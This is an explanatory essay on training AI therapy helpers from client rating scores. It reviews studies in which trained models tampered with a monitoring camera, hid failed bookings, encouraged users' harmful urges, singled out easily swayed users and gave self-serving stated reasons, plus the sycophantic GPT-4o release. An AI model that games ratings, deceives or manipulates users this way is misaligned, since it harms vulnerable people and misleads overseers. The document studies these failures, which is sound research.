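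Some approval comes from a model that has learned from past cases to predict which actions end well, which places it between a pure forecast and an observed outcome. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Nathan Heath tested this kind of approval in a small simulated world where an agent can tamper with the camera that monitors it. In the published results he started from, ordinary training led to tampering in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with exact approval led to no tampering and to the intended behavior in 99.9%. With the best learned approval, Heath also saw no tampering, but the agent showed the intended behavior in only 11.9% of cases. He used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of his agents failed at the task. An agent that can't do the task may not be able to cheat at it either, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is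 safe.

### The case for waiting until the consequences are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that raters should see more of the outcome. It observes that a rating at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. A customer who rates a shopping assistant highly is predicting that she'll be happy with the television. The assistant can raise her rating by finding her a better television or by making her too optimistic about a bad one.

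Liang and colleagues distinguish two quantities. The foresight value is how well the customer expects things to turn out, given what she believes after the conversation. The hindsight value is how well a model of the world, without access to the conversation, predicts they will turn out. The model may be wrong, but the assistant can't bias its predictions in its own favor by talking to the customer. So Liang and colleagues showed raters a simulated outcome before they gave their rating.

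In their main experiment, a chatbot knew the features and prices of three products, and a customer who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, had to ask about them. The researchers scored each customer's decision for its real usefulness. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, for a maximum of 1.

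A large language model played the customers and rated two chatbots. One chatbot learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. During training, its ratings rose while the usefulness of the purchases fell below zero, and it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The other learned from ratings given after the simulated customers found out whether the product met their requirement. Its ratings and the usefulness of the purchases both rose.

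Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots look equally good by their ratings at the end of the conversation. Those ratings correlated with usefulness to a statistically significant degree for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. This is the same surrogate problem as with the steady and the flattering helper, now with real people. Whether a high rating indicates a good outcome depends on how the chatbot learned to get it. The study used ready-made replies in ten shopping scenarios, so participants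 had less at stake than Nora does.

The effects also seem to have spread beyond shopping. The original model averaged 0.44 on a set of tests for made-up information, where higher scores are better. It averaged 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

Farquhar and colleagues replied to this work in the MONA paper. They class sycophancy, the problem Liang and colleagues set out to address, as single-step gaming. They focus instead on plans that need several steps, and cite the loan experiment as a case where feedback based on simulated outcomes fails. They would rather rely on forecasts and address sycophancy in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for judging the system's work.

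Both results can be right, because only one of the outcomes could be influenced. Nothing the chatbot tells the customer will change whether a television has 8K resolution. In the loan experiment, the outcome depended on a later decision that the first step could influence. Nora's progress score is more like the loan decision. It depends on what she does all week and on her opinion of the week, and the helper can influence both.

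Hindsight would still help with false promises. If the helper tells Nora in session 3 that another week of breathing exercises will get her onto a train, she'll know by session 4 whether it did. Hindsight would not help with the advice to take taxis, because she'd have a pleasant week and give the helper credit for it. A simulation of Nora could show the harm of relying on taxis over the next six months, if anyone could build one accurate enough. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in several stages.

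### Adding up the changes

Raw progress scores are a poor way to compare sessions with different clients. A client who arrives at 30 gives the helper a higher reward than one who arrives at 15, whatever the helper does. Rewarding the change from one score to the next is an obvious improvement.

Suppose Nora opens five sessions with scores of 18, 20, 19, 24 and 27. The changes are +2, −1, +5 and +3, which add up to 9. This is also her last score minus her first, 27 − 18. It works for any series of scores:

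(s₂ − s₁) + (s₃ − s₂) + … + (sₙ − sₙ₋₁) = sₙ − s₁

Every score in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel.

A helper trained to maximize the sum of the changes is therefore trained to maximize the total improvement, just as if developers had measured Nora only at the beginning and the end. Asking her every week doesn't shorten the helper's horizon, because the horizon depends on which changes training credits to which session.

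| Session | Score at the start | Credit if only the next change counts | Credit if all later changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | +2 | +9 |
| 2 | 20 | −1 | +7 |
| 3 | 19 | +5 | +8 |
| 4 | 24 | +3 | +3 |

Both columns come from the same five forms. If only the next change in score counts, training discourages whatever the helper did in session 2, but if all later changes count, training encourages it. Encouraging it is right if session 2 was when they first planned the train ride, but wrong if the helper spent the session persuading Nora to expect less of life, so that she marks herself higher from then on. We can't tell from the scores which of these happened.

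Rewarding changes in a score is a standard way to help a reinforcement learning system learn when its real reward is rare. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that developers can add such rewards to an existing one without changing which policies are best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against the common misreading that a system can therefore never earn anything by going around in circles. Single steps around a circle can earn a positive added reward, and only the total over the whole path is the same for every policy. A helper with a one-session horizon responds to the single steps, so the theorem doesn't protect Nora from it.

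Summed changes are safer than summed raw scores in one respect, because they don't reward the helper for extra sessions in which the client doesn't improve. If developers used a long horizon and added up Nora's alliance scores, ten sessions at 37 would total 370 and thirty would total 1,110, so the helper could get more reward by keeping her as a client.

A change in score can also reflect a change in the client's standards. Carroll and colleagues let each reward depend on the state of the person giving it, so in their terms Nora's 18 in session 1 and her 27 in session 5 come from two different judges. If Nora in session 1 would have rated her session 5 life a 23, then only five of the nine points reflect improvements in her life, and the other four come from lower standards.

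### Gaining from a low start

An improvement of 9 points can come from a higher final score or a lower first one. In the theory, the first score doesn't matter. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the system's starting state does not depend on its policy, so the system cannot change the first score. This holds for Nora only if she fills in the first form before the helper has any influence on her.

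Suppose the app begins with a friendly introductory chat in which the helper asks her to describe her worst panic attack and everything she has given up because of it. Then she fills in the form and scores 14 instead of 18. If she reaches 27 as before, her improvement is 13 instead of 9, although her life has gone the same way. It would be hard to catch a helper doing this, because a good therapist might ask the same questions for good reasons.

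The one-session horizon makes this problem worse. If training adds up all the changes, lowering a score in the middle gains nothing, because it makes one change smaller and the next one larger by the same amount. But when each session gets credit only for its own change, a lower score reduces the previous session's credit and increases the present one's. A helper that talks with Nora before she fills in the form could then earn more credit every week by making her gloomy first. An app that rewards the change in mood from the start of a session to its end has the same weakness if the helper speaks before the first rating. The remedy is to collect the score before anything else, as therapists using the ORS do.

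Developers might also reward improvements and ignore declines, so that the helper isn't penalized when a client's score falls for an unrelated reason, such as a bereavement. But then gains and losses would no longer cancel, and a score that fell and recovered would earn a reward even though the client had made no overall progress. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball and move away repeatedly instead of trying to win.

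*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for an agent crossing a grid. Gains and losses cancel around any closed loop, so an agent rewarded only for gains accumulates reward on every lap. It could collect up to about 2.0 in total by stepping back and forth between two neighboring squares, with later rewards counting slightly less, compared with at most 1 for walking to the goal.

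If Nora's score swung between 20 and 26, a helper rewarded only for gains would earn 6 points every second session, even though she wouldn't be improving overall. With a long horizon, the helper would have an incentive to cause the drops. With a one-session horizon, it would earn nothing whether her score fell or stayed the same, so it would have no incentive to cause a drop or to prevent one.

### How later sessions get back into training

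Suppose the developers avoid all these mistakes. Nora fills in the form first, declines count, and each session gets credit for only one score. Later sessions can still influence training through decisions the credit rule doesn't cover.

One such decision is whose ratings to train on. Imagine 100 clients, half of whom like reassurance and half of whom like a challenge. The current helper is somewhat too reassuring. Between rounds of training, 10% of the clients who like reassurance leave, as do 30% of those who like a challenge. After three rounds, about 36 clients who like reassurance remain and about 17 who like a challenge. Reassurance now suits 68% of the clients who give ratings, even though no client's preference has changed, so further training will favor it more.

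*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, simulates this with a news recommender. In the simulation, seeing an article on a topic makes a user more interested in that topic, and users who don't like the top article use the service less. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left.

Developers also decide which version of the model to keep. If they choose by client retention or any other long-term measure, they give the helper an incentive to pursue results months away. Krueger and colleagues found that selection can create such an incentive even when it is based only on the latest reward.

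In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Training credited each move only with its immediate reward, so the agent should have learned to defect. Cooperation is a bad sign in this test because it means that later rewards have somehow influenced training.

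With ordinary training of this kind, the agents almost never learned to cooperate. The researchers then added an outer loop, in which they trained many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now cooperated, especially in large groups with frequent selection. The selection compared only the agents' rewards in the most recent round, but an agent that cooperated in that round had probably also cooperated in the round before, so its reward included the benefit of its own earlier cooperation.

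The same could happen with Nora's helper. In the invented table of four ways to spend a session, fostering reliance lowered that day's rating by one point and raised every later rating by one point. If these effects accumulate, a version that fosters reliance every week will differ from one that gives ordinary support by −1, 0, +1, +2, +3 and +4 points over six sessions. Developers who compare the two versions only on their sixth-week ratings will see a four-point advantage and keep the one that fosters reliance. This can happen even though they haven't measured anything long-term, because each version has been seeing its own clients for six weeks and the earlier sessions affect the sixth rating.

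The recommender simulation gave a similar result. With selection, the system became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the user base changed faster. Selection increased these changes only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them in less accurate ones. So a test on an early, weak version of a helper might miss the problem.

Krueger and colleagues also found a failure without any outer loop. They tested Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. Even when the agent was set to ignore all future reward, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves, so they tended to happen in high-reward rounds, and the estimate wrongly attributed that reward to the current move.

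By the same reasoning, sessions in which the helper fosters reliance would average 1.5 points higher than ordinary support sessions over the six weeks, even though fostering reliance lowers that day's rating by a point each time. A learning method that only averages ratings would therefore misjudge the effect of fostering reliance.

The agent in the game couldn't see its previous move, so memory across sessions could help. If training takes Nora's history into account, it can compare sessions with clients who have the same history, and the sessions that foster reliance get ratings one point lower. Comparing two possible replies at the same point in a conversation would also work. But memory also lets the helper continue a manipulation from week to week, as long as each step raises that session's rating.

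Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. After each step, every agent moves to a different copy of the environment, so a competitor benefits from its earlier moves instead of the agent itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, this mostly brought cooperation back down to the level without selection, though groups of ten agents with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For Nora, context swapping would mean talking to a different version of the helper each week. It did not work well in the recommender simulation, which is closer to her situation because users can leave and their interests can change.

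## What models have learned from short-horizon feedback

So far, Nora's helper has flattered her only because flattery scored higher under invented numbers. The most direct test of whether training on ratings really teaches models such tricks used conversations with just one or two replies.

### Training on invented users

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked with invented users, and a second language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to give more replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations and fewer like those in the thumbs-down ones. They repeated this with each updated model until the ratings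 stopped rising.

The conversations started from about 128,000 different situations, so the model couldn't succeed by memorizing answers. They fell into four settings.

| Setting | Replies | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful urge | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a trip or event | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk users out of booking |
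| Advice on a risky step | 2 | A user who took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement | To agree with even the most extreme views |

In therapy talk, each user described one of 12 problems, such as gambling, drinking or violence. One invented user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

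Before training, the model behaved well in almost all of these situations. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. This surprised the researchers, because their method can only reinforce things the model happens to say. Some of the model's mostly decent replies were slightly more indulgent than others and got better ratings, and that seems to have been enough. The same thing happened with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest more than three times the size of the Llama model.

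Therapy talk has the shortest possible horizon. The model gives one reply, receives one rating and never interacts with the user again, so it can't gain anything by changing her. It can still earn a good rating, because she already wants approval for something harmful. Williams and colleagues chose the term feedback gaming because the model exploits the way a person already gives ratings, without altering it. In theory, a short horizon can't prevent this kind of single-step trick, and the model here learned one.

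The advice setting is more like training on a progress score. The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling or neglecting her medication. If she goes ahead, the simulation gives her a good experience, and she may rate the next reply higher. Training scored each conversation by its average rating, so the first reply got some of the credit for that later rating. The model learned to play down the dangers, and users became much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, since harmful choices don't reliably make people happier. But a helper that suggests taxis to Nora would earn its reward in the same way.

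### Finding the vulnerable users

In these first experiments, every user gave good ratings to harmful replies. Many real therapy clients would prefer a difficult truth, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-talk experiment with two groups of users. One group, which they called gameable, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges, and the other rewarded it for sound advice. The model could see notes about each user, such as that she was independent or that she trusted the chatbot's advice too much.

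Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to pick them out. It encouraged their harmful urges and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows why small numbers don't protect these users. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 4, while the others rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8. If p is the probability that a user is gameable, encouragement has the higher expected rating when

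9p + 2(1 − p) > 4p + 8(1 − p)

or when p is above about 55%. If the model knows only that 2% of users are gameable, sound advice is always better. But suppose 90% of gameable users show some sign of it, compared with 1% of the others. About 65% of the users who show the sign are then gameable, so encouraging them pays. The average rating across all users rises by only 0.03 points, so a developer watching the average would probably notice nothing.

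Models can use many kinds of signs to identify gameable users. Williams and colleagues worried that notes about gullibility made the task too easy, so they tried other differences, this time with half of the users gameable. In one test, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use the color faster than it had learned to use the notes, perhaps because the notes had made it more careful at first. In another test, the users started out identical and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

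This personalization supports the information claim in a narrow sense, because ratings of single replies were enough to teach the model to treat different people differently. But the model had learned what each kind of user rewards, and for gameable users that was the opposite of what helped them.

Paid raters are harder to exploit like this, because a model normally has no information about the individual who will judge its reply. Nora's helper, however, has a lot of information about her, which it needs in order to adapt.

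### Safeguards that hid the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two common safeguards. One was to mix in examples from public datasets that teach models to prefer harmless replies. In therapy conversations, this made little difference, even when such examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that used the removed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

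The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to encourage harmful urges by training on the borderline ones that remained. In booking, the researchers had explicitly instructed the filter to treat hiding an error from the user as deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started talking users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The filter often missed this. In Nora's case, a filter might catch a helper that told her to give up trains for good but miss one that told her every week that there was no hurry.

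On standard public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference. Adding the safety examples improved the scores but left behavior in therapy conversations mostly unchanged, so a developer relying on those tests might have become more confident in a harmful model.

The likely reason is that the test questions didn't contain the signs that trigger the behavior. To find the behavior, developers would have to look at conversations like the ones the model was trained on, and at how it treats different kinds of client.

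Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasons before replying. It almost always wrote that it was acting for the user's good, even when it recommended drugs. With one man addicted to methamphetamine, it wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy. Training can't have reinforced this as a plan, because each conversation ended after one reply and the model was never rewarded for a user's return. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its reply, and the researchers had used an extreme prompt that repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives.

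### Ten steps, and the limits of the simulation

In theory, longer horizons should make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues ran exploratory experiments with horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, because their method wasn't good enough at optimizing over longer conversations to find whatever strategies were available.

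This result isn't evidence for or against the safety of short horizons. It would be if the ten-step training had worked well and still produced no extra harm. The results at one and two steps do show that severe harm doesn't require a long horizon.

It is less certain how far these experiments apply to Nora. The researchers decided in advance what gameable users would reward, so the experiments show what training does with such users but not how many there are. Language models played all of these users. The trained models were small and date from 2024. Newer models may be better at resisting bad training, or at spotting whom to exploit.

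The users also rated single replies rather than whole sessions. Someone who fills in the Session Rating Scale has had half an hour to notice that the helper agrees with everything, and the form asks whether they worked on what mattered to her. Session ratings could therefore be harder to inflate. But the helper has also had that time to influence her, and nobody has compared the two kinds of rating.

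A brief search found no direct replication with newer models, but there is some related evidence from real people. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who checked their answers to factual and coding questions. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. The training may not be the cause, since those platforms may attract more vulnerable users.

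### Hearts from real users

Meta has trained a model on feedback from real users and tested the result with users. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which they do for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its predictions as a reward in training a larger model, Llama 3 70B, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In the live test, they randomly assigned users to three versions, and each answered at least a million prompts.

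| | Hearts not rewarded | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The 28% increase in hearts is well beyond chance. The smaller increase is less certain, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 19%.

The model said goodbye more often because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Han and colleagues found this repetition only in that version, but both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

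Here, training on user feedback led the chatbot to end conversations early, although people usually worry that such training will make a chatbot keep them talking. This happened because the reward covered only one reply at a time, which left out whatever good the rest of the conversation might have done.

Asking fewer questions would be a serious problem in therapy. In one comparison, a user said that the day was going badly. Both replies offered to talk about it, but the one that Han and colleagues' model predicted would get a heart left out the other's closing question, "What's on your mind?" It ended instead with a list of resources and the reassurance that tough times are temporary. If Nora's helper had stopped without asking a question, it would not have learned about her fear of fainting.

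The number of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, so the training had its largest effect in conversations that resemble therapy. The main visible change was a more cheerful tone. Nobody measured whether users were better off. Training for hearts also conflicted with safety, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

Han and colleagues chose hearts over other signals partly because hearts predict retention. New users whose share of replies with hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. So a measure that covered up to two weeks helped determine a reward that covered one reply. Using retention once to choose a signal puts much less pressure on the model than training it on retention would, but it is another way for users' later behavior to affect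 short-horizon training.

### The thumbs-up in ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

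The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the mixture of rewards OpenAI already used in training. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favor more agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and relied on the users' response.

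Because this was not a controlled experiment, we don't know how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or whether it would have appeared without the update's other changes. The same update changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Still, the ratings were only one reward among several, and nobody was trying to produce a bad result. OpenAI also tested the model before release and missed the problem.

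In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead. This plan is close to YouTube's remedy for clickbait and the reverse of the middle proposal. It would discourage flattery, but it could also reward a model for encouraging reliance.

### High ratings for harmful replies

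Training on ratings can reinforce harmful replies only if people rate those replies well. Some evidence on whether they do comes from ordinary use rather than training experiments.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software designed to protect users' privacy to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for ones that could lead people to believe false things, adopt value judgments that weren't really theirs, or act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word before coming back for more.

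Even the most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are closer to what Nora talks about.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. After sending messages that Claude had drafted, some users wrote things like "it wasn't me" and regretted not following their own intuition. Because this regret came later, a rating collected at the end of the session would have missed it.

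These findings are observational and cover only people who chose to give a rating. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they couldn't see what users did next. Sharma and colleagues also point out that some people may truly want to defer to an AI.

But the findings weaken one of the better arguments for a short horizon. In the invented table of Nora's four options, fostering reliance lowered today's rating by one point, so a one-session horizon discouraged it. If clients enjoy handing over their decisions from the start, that drop disappears. If fostering reliance instead raised today's rating by one point, it would beat ordinary support even with a one-session horizon.

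More indirect rewards may have the same problem. Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that had learned to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and found that it sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user.

Experiments make it easier to separate the effect of sycophantic replies from differences in the kind of person who asks for them. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people got advice about a conflict with someone else from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who got sycophantic advice rated the replies as better, trusted the AI more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to take steps to repair the conflict.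 This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

Suppose Nora has quarreled with her sister, who was going to come with her on the first train ride. A helper that takes Nora's side might get a high alliance score that evening and leave her with nobody to travel with. Her progress score might eventually drop, since it includes a line for close relationships, but she might also feel better for a week because somebody agreed with her.

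### Topics chosen by an inferred alliance score

SupervisorBot, the software by Lin and colleagues that recommends topics to human therapists, comes closest to training on the alliance itself. To compare the patient's words with the 36 statements of its alliance questionnaire, the software turns each statement, and each thing the patient says, into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. It then compares two lists, a and b, with the formula

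similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The score rises when the patient's words resemble statements that describe a good alliance and falls when they resemble statements that describe a bad one.

Scoring a patient's words by resemblance is a crude substitute for asking the patient. "You understand me" and "you don't understand me" are about the same thing and share most of their words, so such a method may give them similar scores. The score also can't reflect anything the patient thinks but doesn't say.

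The software chooses among seven topics that it found automatically in old sessions, including self-discovery, play, painful emotions such as anger and sadness, and practical ways to deal with stress. Lin and colleagues trained it on transcripts of more than 950 sessions, holding back 5% of the data for testing. It learned only from these records, without trying out recommendations on patients.

To evaluate it, they compared its recommendations with the topics that therapists in the held-back data had chosen. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.46, depending on the patients' condition, the learning method and the part of the alliance used as reward. With all conditions combined, the best version reached 0.38.

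A follow-up paper, *Psychotherapy AI Companion with Reinforcement Learning Recommendations and Interpretable Policy Dynamics* (Lin, Cecchi and Bouneffouf, 2023), measured how often the software picked the same topic as the therapist. Of the 45 combinations tested, two reached 64% and 37 were below 6%. Choosing among the seven topics at random would give about 14%.

The follow-up also shows that the choice of reward matters. One version for patients with depression tended to move from anger and sadness to play when rewarded for agreement on the tasks of therapy, but to stay with the painful emotions when rewarded for agreement on goals. The results don't show which would be better for the patient.

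*Conversational Topic Recommendation in Counseling and Psychotherapy with Decision Transformer* (Gunal, Lin and Bouneffouf, 2024) replaced the learning method with one that predicts the next topic from the preceding turns, topics and rewards. The highest correlation with therapists' choices was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for the best older method when the earlier test was repeated.

All of these tests measure agreement with therapists. That is a reasonable way to judge imitation, but the reward was meant to help find what strengthens the alliance. If the software correctly recommended asking about sadness where therapists had moved on to something else, its agreement score would go down. The tests therefore don't measure whether learning from the alliance score added anything useful, or whether patients would rate a session higher or recover sooner if the therapist followed the recommendations.

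Gunal and colleagues describe user testing as a possible future step. They warn that a fixed list of topics could limit counselors' ability to fit a session to the patient, and suggest adding direct user input to the reward. If those users were patients, the system would come close to the middle proposal.

### Rewarding clinical skill instead

Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, also trained a model on a score for each session, but the score came from a judge outside the conversation. Their helper, a small model called Qwen3-4B, talked with simulated patients for ten turns. Another language model then read the conversation and scored it on nine skills from a scale that supervisors use to assess cognitive behavioral therapists. These include setting an agenda, working collaboratively and giving homework. The judge also checked for four safety violations, such as giving medical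 advice or failing to respond to a crisis. The reward was

(sum of the nine skill scores) − 0.1 × (number of violations)

with each skill scored from 0 to 1. Missing a crisis therefore cost the helper only 0.1 out of a possible 9 points, as much as a drop of 0.6 on the original six-point scale for a single skill. Even this small penalty seems to have mattered. In the version with the penalty, the rate of violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20 according to human raters. When Huang and colleagues left it out, violations increased.

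Licensed therapists who didn't know which model they were rating gave average skill scores of 0.15 before training and 0.57 after. These were close to the scores of 0.16 and 0.59 from the AI judge that supplied the reward, so there is no sign that the model had learned only how to score well with that judge.

An outside judge of this kind should be less prone to reward flattery than a client, since it checks for specific things a good therapist would do. But it applies the same standards to every client, so Nora has little say in what suits her. It also scores what the helper does rather than what happens to the client afterwards, and simulated patients have no real recovery to measure.

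Homework is the skill that matters most for Nora's train ride, because she has to take the ride between sessions. A reward for clinical skill can favor planning the ride even if she dislikes the conversation. After training, the model sometimes suggested small experiments, such as sitting with someone for five minutes without talking. But homework was the skill it learned least well, with its score from Huang and colleagues' AI judge rising from 0 to only 0.17.

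## Ways an AI helper could use session feedback

In most experiments so far, developers trained a model to raise a score. Therapists in the feedback trials only read the scores, and an AI helper could do the same. If its input includes Nora's past totals, it can respond to a low one by asking her what went wrong, and its training need not depend on whether her next total is higher. The score is then information for the helper, and it becomes a reward when developers use it to decide which of the helper's habits to strengthen.

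Developers can slip from one use to the other without noticing. For example, they might train the helper to imitate its own best-rated sessions. Williams and colleagues trained their models in much the same way, by reinforcing the best-rated conversations, and those models learned to encourage harmful urges. Developers might also instruct the helper to aim for 40 out of 40. A capable model may then try to charm Nora during the session, even if no training follows.

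The five designs below use the scores in different ways. Much of the evidence for them comes from human therapists, health apps with fixed content and small simulated worlds, so applying it to a helper that talks freely with Nora takes some inference.

### Copying therapists who use the forms

Developers could train the helper to imitate feedback-informed therapists, using transcripts with the client's scores attached. It would learn what such a therapist says after a 34.3 on the Session Rating Scale (SRS), or after three weeks without progress on the Outcome Rating Scale (ORS). Nora's ratings would affect only the helper's next replies. Training wouldn't reward the helper for those ratings, so it would create no incentive to inflate them.

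The transcripts would have to show therapists responding to the forms, so a recording that stops when the therapist hands the client the SRS misses the most useful part. Low scores are also scarce. Lin and colleagues trained their topic recommender on more than 950 sessions. If one session in ten had a score low enough to discuss, a collection of that size would contain about 95 such discussions, spread across clients' many different problems. Many therapists also ignore the forms, as about half did in one Dutch trial, and a helper that copied them would learn to ignore the forms too.

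A good therapist may carry on after one low score because she knows the client and has reasons for her plan. The lever experiment by Swamy and colleagues suggests that a helper that copies her will also carry on, even though it may have chosen its own plan out of habit. Asking the client about the score is safer to copy, because it is the right response whether the plan is good or bad.

The helper could also read more than the two totals. In their 2025 review, de Jong and colleagues describe a ten-day group treatment in which patients reported daily how they were using the skills they had learned. Patients who used the skills more, and with more confidence, had milder symptoms and greater well-being. The helper would learn more from asking Nora whether she tried the train ride than from a total of 19.1. The review also cites a study in which therapists with feedback were quicker than those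 without it to get to the topics that patients had rated as important.

Even if this training doesn't reward ratings, earlier training might have. Developers would normally start from a general chatbot, and companies have trained some of these partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. Training the chatbot to imitate therapists may hide a habit of flattery without removing it, and the habit could reappear in situations the transcripts don't include.

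In one run of their loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so training encouraged the model to mention the applicant's nationality. The model still didn't mention it and conveyed it through the wording instead. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, which affected what it tried during training. That habit was harmless, but a helper that starts out flattering people could also keep doing so even when training rewards it for stopping.

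When human therapists receive feedback, their clients' symptoms improve by about 0.15 standard deviations more, on average, than without it. An AI helper that copies how therapists respond to feedback might get some of that benefit, but this is an inference. The helper would also be limited to responses that the recorded therapists used.

### Alerts that bring in a clinician

In a more cautious design, a clinician, rather than the helper, responds to Nora's scores. Software compares them with those of similar clients, as the OQ system does, and alerts the clinician if they are low or falling. The clinician then reads the session, talks to Nora and decides whether to change the plan, add phone calls or take over.

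Having clinicians call only the clients who go off track would take far less of their time than giving every client therapy. Suppose 1,000 clients use the helper and 300 go off track, which is in the middle of Lambert's range. One 45-minute call to each of those 300 would take 225 hours, while ten 45-minute sessions for all 1,000 would take 7,500 hours.

The helper still has no incentive to inflate the scores, as long as alerts don't count against it. If developers penalized it for every alert because clinicians are expensive, training would favor whatever keeps clients just above the threshold, including complimenting them right before they fill in the form. The cost of clinicians also gives developers an incentive to set the threshold too low. Clients who stop filling in the forms need a separate rule, since a missing score can't trigger an alert.

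Early alerts could improve on ordinary stepped care, in which clients start with a light treatment and move to a more intensive one if it fails. *Clinically sufficient classification accuracy and key predictors of treatment failure*, a paper on online therapy for insomnia, points out that people who need more intensive treatment must first go through one or more treatments that fail. It reports that 25 to 65% of patients, depending on the study, don't get a satisfactory result from cognitive behavioral therapy.

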